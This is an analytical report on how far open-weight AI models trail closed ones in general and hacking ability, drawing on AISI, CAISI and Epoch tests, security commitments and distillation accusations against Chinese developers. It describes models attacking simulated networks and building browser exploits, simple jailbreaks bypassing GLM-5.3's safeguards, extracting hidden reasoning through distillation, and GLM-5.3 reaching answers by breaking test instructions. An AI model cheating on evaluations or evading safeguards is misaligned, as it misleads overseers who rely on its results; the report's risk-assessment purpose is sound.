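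The Progress Index, Epoch's index and CAISI's overall score all use item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models evaluated on different tests, and its ability scale has no upper limit. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

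*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from July 2026, describes the theoretical argument that weaker and stronger models will converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, because the stronger model runs out of room to improve. The paper is about long-run trends, but the mathematics scores above show the same effect in a single test. scaling01's projections depend heavily on whether the measure has an upper limit. They show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never catching up on Epoch's unlimited scale.

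*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead uses new tests for each period. It found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that started the trend toward extended reasoning in September 2024. Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 also run from the day o1-preview came out, so the Progress Index counts R1 as having caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found R1 12 points short and did not count open-weight models as having caught up until DeepSeek released an improved version in May 2025, which by itself doubles the measured lag.

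### Effort in testing, and models nobody can test

A model's score also depends on the prompt the tester uses and how long the tester lets the model work on a task. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommends. thezvi notes that Moonshot's published results for K3 all used its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than the leading closed models do in comparable tests.

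Some errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores unnoticed. CAISI ran the models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' results to check for such faults. If testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models also get more chances to pass a given score early through luck, since the first model to pass has often had a slightly lucky run.

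The largest omission, by contrast, makes the lag look shorter. Every estimate here counts from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the same ability for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it went on sale. Such delays can't simply be added to the lag, because open developers also take time between training and release.

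### A range to use

As of December 2026, a careful estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. The lower end is Epoch's average under its lenient rule, and K3.1 Pro's lag on the Progress Index will reach four months at the start of January unless a better open-weight model comes out first. The upper end is CAISI's result for V4 Pro and also the lowest estimate from private tests. Epoch's average under its stricter rule is six months.

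Readers can check whether their decision would change if the lag were two months rather than ten. Two months is realistic just after a strong open release, for abilities close to what the popular benchmarks test. Ten is plausible for unfamiliar tasks, or as the time until someone releases an open model that matches the best closed one. Most of the private results predate K3 and K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap, so ten months is best treated as a cautious upper estimate.

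The range refers to the day the weights come out, but not all attackers will be ready to use them that day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates this lag from the time a particular actor needs to find an adequate substitute. A gang that must first rent suitable chips may need longer than the lag, while a state that trains good models itself may already have a substitute.

The longest lags have become much shorter since 2024. Epoch reported that year that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, 2026), and none of the general estimates from 2026 is close to 22 months. yaroslavvb's figures peak at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fall to between two and three and a half months. The shortest lags have hardly changed. Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days in 2024 and K3.1 Pro by 64 in 2026. Not every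 measure shows the gap narrowing steadily. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, then grew until the spring of 2026.

A month of lag may also represent more progress than it used to. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a leading model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the period before. thezvi makes the same point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now". A rough way to convert lag into capability is to use the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. If open-weight models follow the same path, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the best closed model can, and one eight months behind can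 complete tasks a quarter as long.

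## Measure the gap in hacking ability separately

The four-to-eight-month gap is in general ability. A security floor exists largely because of a few dangerous skills, and an open-weight model can be much better or worse at those than its general score suggests.

CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old. Kimi roughly matched GPT-5 on tests of knowledge and mathematics but was far behind in hacking. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3 per cent and GPT-5 scored 89.8. Kimi was slightly ahead on one set of competition mathematics problems. But on Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, it scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Someone who looked only at the knowledge and mathematics scores would have wrongly concluded that a model with GPT-5's hacking ability was now free to download.

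General scores can also make an open-weight model look less dangerous than it is. CAISI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about six months behind in general ability. But it judged the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A defender who planned around the general figure would have overestimated the gap in hacking ability by about two months.

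Part of the difference comes from what developers choose to train. Z.ai trained the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

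### Small tasks and a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the hacking lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when released. AISI calculated their lags using a formula similar to the one above.

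Part of the study used 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need more than that. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

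AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out everything else alone. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at every difficulty level, though the top level had only eight tasks, so the result there is less certain. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, by then almost seven months old. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September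 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

V4 Pro's result in the simulated network doesn't fit the new range. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro was at least seven months behind the leading models. AISI's range describes the best open-weight model on each test, which is the one an attacker would choose.

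The lag in the network may be longer partly because an attack with many steps magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong model completes each step 98 per cent of the time and a weaker one 94 per cent. Over 32 steps, the strong model would finish 52 per cent of its attacks (0.98³²) and the weaker one 14 per cent (0.94³²). Real models can often retry a failed step, which makes the difference smaller. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers a looser explanation in *Import AI 465*, that open-weight models can seem strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, since the test can't distinguish a model that stalls because it lacks a hacking skill from one that stalls because it loses track of a long plan.

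The open-weight models were also cheaper, V4 Pro by a very wide margin. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One attempt at the network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
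| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

At these prices, an attacker could run V4 Pro in the network about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with anything the model can do occasionally, but not with steps it can't do at all. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so the real costs may differ.

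AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The simulated network probably overstates what models could do in real attacks, because nobody defends it and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI has fewer networks than tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The study's most important limit is that both of its open-weight models matched only closed models from before those jumps. Their lags therefore gave little indication of how long an open-weight model would take to match Mythos Preview.

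### Kimi K3 and full control of a target

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in the same month as the study, and its general scores put it only one to five months behind the leading models. It looked like the first serious test of whether open-weight models would follow the April jump. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it before Moonshot published the weights and found it well behind the leaders in hacking.

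The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make software do something its makers did not intend. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each. The model earns partial credit for milestones, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker likes, which would let the attacker take over the target.

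K3 scored 32 per cent in an assessment where GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 also fell short of Mythos Preview, which had scored 57.2 per cent in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month.

Partial credit makes K3 look closer to the leaders than it was in practice. K3 earned almost a third of the available milestones but didn't achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. An exploit that only crashes a browser is of little use to someone who needs to take over a machine. Even so, K3 may have some ability to achieve full code execution. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, at the usual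 95 per cent confidence level.

In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts in May. A one-in-ten success rate is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. In a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

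The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' usual filters. Customers can't do this, so the comparison exaggerates K3's disadvantage against the services criminals can buy. But a thief who stole the American models' weights would get them without the filters, so the comparison is suitable for judging what theft would add.

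*The Decoder*'s *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's unusual profile may have come from distillation. If a developer trains a new model on the answers of a closed model that refuses to help with hacking, the new model may pick up the general ability without the hacking ability. Neither institute endorsed this explanation. If it is right, the protection is fragile, because a developer can also train a model directly on hacking, as Z.ai did a few weeks later.

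### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and considered it dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on ExploitBench. Like K3, it was closer to the leaders at the early stages of an attack than at turning a flaw into a working exploit.

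An independent estimate put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models than its CyberGym score suggests. Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into an index like the one it uses for general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, and that closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. Epoch's average gap for general ability was four months, though that figure came from earlier models.

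Interpreting scores like these also requires checking how the model got its answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it reached correct answers by breaking the instructions. A model that cheats on a test may appear more skilled than it is, although breaking the test's rules would not count against it in a real attack.

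Epoch then tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla's fixes for security flaws in Firefox become public before the updated browser reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six recent Firefox releases without human help, at roughly $1,000 each. A user who opened a malicious web page could have lost private files and saved passwords.

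This was a controlled experiment, and building an exploit from a published repair is easier than discovering an unknown flaw. Still, in the July K3 assessment, the best open-weight model failed to take full control in any of its 41 attempts on Chrome's engine, and by October a newer one was reliably producing exploits for another major browser. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but anyone who had relied on the July result to plan for a long delay would have been badly wrong.

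The experiment also shows a danger that the lag doesn't measure. An attacker using the patch gap has to act before the next browser update, so once an open-weight model can build these exploits cheaply, a better closed model makes little difference to that attack.

### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in September 2026 that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

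Being strong in the same way doesn't mean GLM-5.3 is equally strong, and Epoch's lag of six to seven months doesn't show whether it is. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, but counting from Epoch's publication in October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced it.

The evidence is better for attacks on whole networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's latest model with one that Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and it didn't refuse any of the tasks.

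Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives AISI's detailed results:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections such as antivirus software; the model starts inside | Complete attack in 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 of 23 on average | Complete attack in 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
| A harder version; the model starts outside, with only a vulnerable website to attack | Complete attack in 1 of 10 | None complete; step 21 of 23 at best |
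| Well-secured network with no known way in | None in 12 | None in 12 |

K3.1 Pro's small advantage means nothing with so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two in ten with a rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. The test could also have missed a somewhat larger difference between the models. But both can clearly attack a small network with basic protections, at least when nobody is defending it.

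Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs. If failed runs cost about the same, one success would cost around $140 in the easier network and $420 in the harder one, which is still trivial for a criminal gang.

K3.1 Pro went on sale about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out nearly five months after. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks, so an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5 in these networks probably matches Mythos Preview too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about seven months before the K3.1 Pro weights came out in early November. That gap is near the short end of the six to 18 months that Anthropic had expected before other companies released similar models,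 and well short of the 11 months that scaling01 forecast for general ability.

The seven-month gap applies to attacks on networks. AISI didn't test whether K3.1 Pro can build exploits, the skill Mythos Preview was best known for. The simulated companies also all kept their systems on their own premises, without cloud services, and the two easier networks contained an attack route that AISI had deliberately left open.

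By the time K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, the best closed models had improved further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier during 2027, so for now only closed models, which a security floor could protect, have this ability.

The table brings together the hacking lags, counted from closed models' public releases.

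| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking score | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined hacking index | 6 to 7 |
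| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new simulated networks | 4.5 to 5 |

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for hacking as well, close to the range for general ability, but models differ widely. K3 scored close to the frontier on general ability when it couldn't complete a single exploit, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in network attacks even after Moonshot had tried to weaken its hacking ability. A signatory that wants to know whether a particular ability is already public has to test the best open-weight models on that ability.

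### What attackers actually use

Many attackers manage with models well behind the frontier. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said older open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, work well enough for many of these groups and have safeguards that are easy to overcome. Much of the models' power comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when a person should step in.

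In one case, attackers chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. The model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike's evidence comes from real victims, so it avoids the main weakness of the simulated networks. However, a security company has an interest in describing serious threats.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees the same development across several sectors. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their speed and low cost to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed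 models.

The evidence doesn't support blaming GLM-5.3 for the rise, even though its weights came out just before the rise began. The NCSC gave no breakdown between open-weight models and resold access to closed ones, and Loui was talking about older models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with AI tools that made attacks faster and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Attacks at this speed also produce a lot of suspicious activity, which gives alert defenders a chance to notice them. The simulated networks don't include such defenders.

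The undercutting argument is right that attackers will use the free model for crime of this kind. A security floor around the newest closed models does nothing for an organisation that attackers can break into with last year's open-weight model. It helps protect organisations that have already dealt with the familiar weaknesses, because attackers need a better model to break into them. If more organisations deal with those weaknesses, old models will become less useful to criminals and the newest ones more worth stealing.

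Some sceptics doubt that even the newest models make much difference. Epoch AI reports their argument that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is good evidence that a company can sell access to a capable model without disaster, but weaker evidence that stolen or downloaded weights would be safe, because they come without the controls on OpenAI's service.

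### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 dates the model's general and hacking abilities by comparing it with older closed models, but gives no such date for biology. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, but they can't safely follow instructions for making a pathogen, so they have to rely on indirect measures.

CAISI tested how willingly several models answered a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a model could be rated less safe for giving detailed but wrong answers. The results also apply to GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place, and someone who has the weights can remove them.

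General science tests do check for correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5 points less than Mythos Preview. On the harder problems of FrontierScience, it scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos Preview. These results suggest that the best open-weight models know nearly as much textbook science as the best closed ones. But Kimi K2 Thinking also nearly matched GPT-5 on knowledge and was still far behind it at hacking. Written questions may be just as poor a measure of practical laboratory skills.

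The hacking lags can't fill this gap, because AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. Until there are better tests, the safe assumption depends on the decision. A public health agency should plan as though open-weight models can already give as much biological help as closed ones. A developer deciding how well to guard its weights should assume they can't, because if that assumption is wrong, the developer has only spent too much on security.

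## List who holds comparable models outside the pledge, and how they caught up

Only a few companies can train models good enough to undercut a security floor, so listing them individually is practical. The list should include some signatories, because they also publish weights. It is harder to establish how the non-signatories caught up. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government say that Chinese developers did it partly by training on American models. If so, the signatories are partly responsible for the size of the lag.

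### How to make the list

For each developer, the list should record which floor it has accepted, whether it publishes its weights, how capable its best model is, and what the public knows about its security.

A developer can commit to one security floor but not another. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Meta, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU Code.

The list has to record whether and when each model was published. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing that model, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. During those intervals, each company had a closed model that someone might have wanted to steal, despite its reputation for openness.

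Independent tests are better evidence of capability than announcements, so the list excludes remarks like those reported in *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (Zhang, 2026). In July, Elon Musk said he expected xAI's Grok 4.5 to outperform Kimi K3, and a Moonshot manager replied, "Let's wait and see."

Security is the hardest entry to fill in. METR found twelve safety policies in December 2025, including those of Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. None came from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai had all signed the Seoul commitments. A policy is only a promise, and a company without one may still guard its weights well, since it has a commercial reason to. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't measure weight security either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal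 jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a model that can be jailbroken may still be stored on a very secure server.

The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the last column, which uses METR's count from a year earlier. It includes Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, as a newer entrant.

| Developer | Floor accepted | Are its weights public? | Capability of a leading model | Published policy on weight security |
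|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Neither Seoul nor the EU Code | Yes, soon after sales begin | Kimi K3.1 Pro: the best open-weight model | None counted |
| DeepSeek | Neither | Yes | V4 Pro: about eight months behind on CAISI's tests | None counted |
| Z.ai | Seoul only | Yes | GLM-5.3: six to seven months behind in hacking | None counted |
| Alibaba | Neither | Many Qwen models are; the largest, sold as "Max", have been closed | No comparable estimate | None counted |
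| Xiaomi | None known | Several MiMo models are | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: below K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index | None counted |
| xAI | Seoul; one chapter of the EU Code | Some older Grok models are | Grok 4.5: no comparable estimate | Yes |
| Meta | Seoul only | The Llama models are; it sells access to Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder: below K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index | Yes |
| Amazon | Both | Ergo is | Ergo: the best American open-weight model, about six months behind | Yes |
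| OpenAI | Both | The gpt-oss models of 2025 are; its best models aren't | GPT-6 Astra: at the closed frontier in hacking | Yes |

### Outsiders who publish

Moonshot and DeepSeek have accepted neither security floor, and they publish the weights of their leading models. These releases determine how capable the best public models are. The less they lag behind the best closed models, the more they undercut a floor.

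How well these developers guard their weights matters less than it would for a closed developer. Someone who stole K3.1 Pro on the day it went on sale would have had the weights 12 days before everyone else. Someone who broke in during training would have gained more, and might have taken the training methods too. Tampering before release is probably a greater danger than theft.

These companies might also stop publishing their weights. Before K3 came out, Nathan Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later (Interconnects, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). Moonshot, at least, looked well funded. It raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level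 territory* (2026). If a company short of money began charging for its best model and withholding the weights, the best open-weight models would improve more slowly, but more developers outside the pledge would have closed models.

### Closed outsiders as easier targets

Alibaba's closed Qwen models are the clearest example of capable weights that neither security floor covers. There is little public evidence about how well Alibaba protects them. It runs a large cloud business and may well protect them better than a small signatory would, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

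A thief comparing targets would care about the chance of success and about how much better the stolen model is than a free one. If p is the chance that a theft succeeds and m is the number of months by which the model leads the best open-weight model, then

expected lead = p × m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signatory's model is six months ahead and a theft has a 2 per cent chance of success, so the thief's expected lead is 0.12 months. If an outsider's closed model is only two months ahead but a theft has a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected lead is 0.6 months, five times as much. Most thieves would target the outsider, and they would still do so if a stricter floor halved the signatory's risk.

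Under the same formula, a closed outsider doesn't matter if its model is no better than the best open-weight one, because m is then zero and nobody gains from stealing the model, however poorly it is guarded. This may be common at present. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked fourth among all models on the Intelligence Index when it came out, so few closed outsiders can have had a better model by that measure. That changes if a closed outsider gets ahead or open developers fall behind.

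Thieves also differ in what they need, which an average doesn't show. A state whose own developers already match the outsider gains nothing from the outsider's model and still has to steal from a signatory. An outsider that keeps its weights closed therefore attracts criminals and less advanced states, while the most capable attackers, the ones SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, remain interested in the best-protected weights.

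A government may be able to get a model without stealing it, by asking a company under its authority for it. The company's security then makes no difference to that government, but it still matters against everyone else. The list can't include a developer that trains a comparable model in secret, which is the case Amodei worries about most.

### Signatories who publish

Amazon, Google and OpenAI have accepted both floors and have also published weights. Lambert calls Google's Gemma 4 a wild success. Nvidia, a Seoul signatory, publishes its Nemotron models. Publishing these weights doesn't break the commitments. A signatory undercuts the floor when the model it releases is close in capability to the ones it protects, and companies that sell closed models have an obvious reason to avoid that. The long lag of Amazon's Ergo is consistent with this incentive.

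Z.ai has less reason for restraint, because open release is central to its business. It signed in Seoul and still published GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking ability. Z.ai published no safety framework for the previous model, GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

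More developers could therefore sign without reducing the undercutting. Moonshot, for example, could sign the Seoul commitments tomorrow and still publish its next model on schedule.

### How distillation works

The outsiders on the list had far fewer advanced chips than the leading American companies, so it is surprising that they stayed so close in capability. American officials' preferred explanation is distillation.

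In distillation, a developer writes many prompts, collects one model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an industry body, calls the first model the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

The technique has become looser since researchers named it in 2015, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In the original version, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives each possible next token y the probability p(y), and the student gives it q(y), training reduces

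−Σ p(y) log q(y)

This is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. But customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so they can only train the student to make the same words more likely, by reducing −log q(y*) for each token y* in the teacher's answer. The student learns which word the teacher chose, but not how probable the alternatives were. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this kind of training.

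The teacher can also grade the student's outputs or supply practice tasks. But distillers often want the teacher's reasoning most, because a student learns more from the full working than from the answer alone. Closed models typically reason at length about hard problems but show customers only a summary or the answer. Distillers can approximate the missing reasoning by giving the teacher a finished answer and asking it to write out, step by step, the thinking that might have led there.

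Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer's filters block, whereas distillation produces an imitation limited to the subjects the distiller asked about and the answers the service returned. The distiller must also use computing power to train it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that it should have kept hidden, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

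Most of the measures in RAND's security levels do not address distillation. Isolated networks and vetted staff keep intruders away from the weights, but a distiller uses the model as a customer. A signatory could in principle reach SL5 and still lose much of its lead to customers who train their own models on the outputs they buy.

A rival that stole a model's weights could also distill the model more effectively, because it could see every output probability and all the hidden reasoning, remove the safeguards, and run as many queries as its chips allowed.

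### The accusations

The most detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

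Anthropic said it identified the companies by tracing some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matching details of the requests in the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

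A larger case followed in the spring. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to extract Claude's capabilities. By September, Anthropic had counted seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi, that had illicitly extracted capabilities since the previous December, according to the radio station WDEZ.

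The US government had joined in by then. On 23 April the White House sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). CyberScoop noted that Kratsios gave no details of how the government got this information. OpenAI was more cautious at first. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*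 (2026). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest accusation in an advisory published on 8 September. They allege that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations by company. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's counts.

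| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and training data; attempts to manipulate Claude Code |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
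| StepFun | No figure | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
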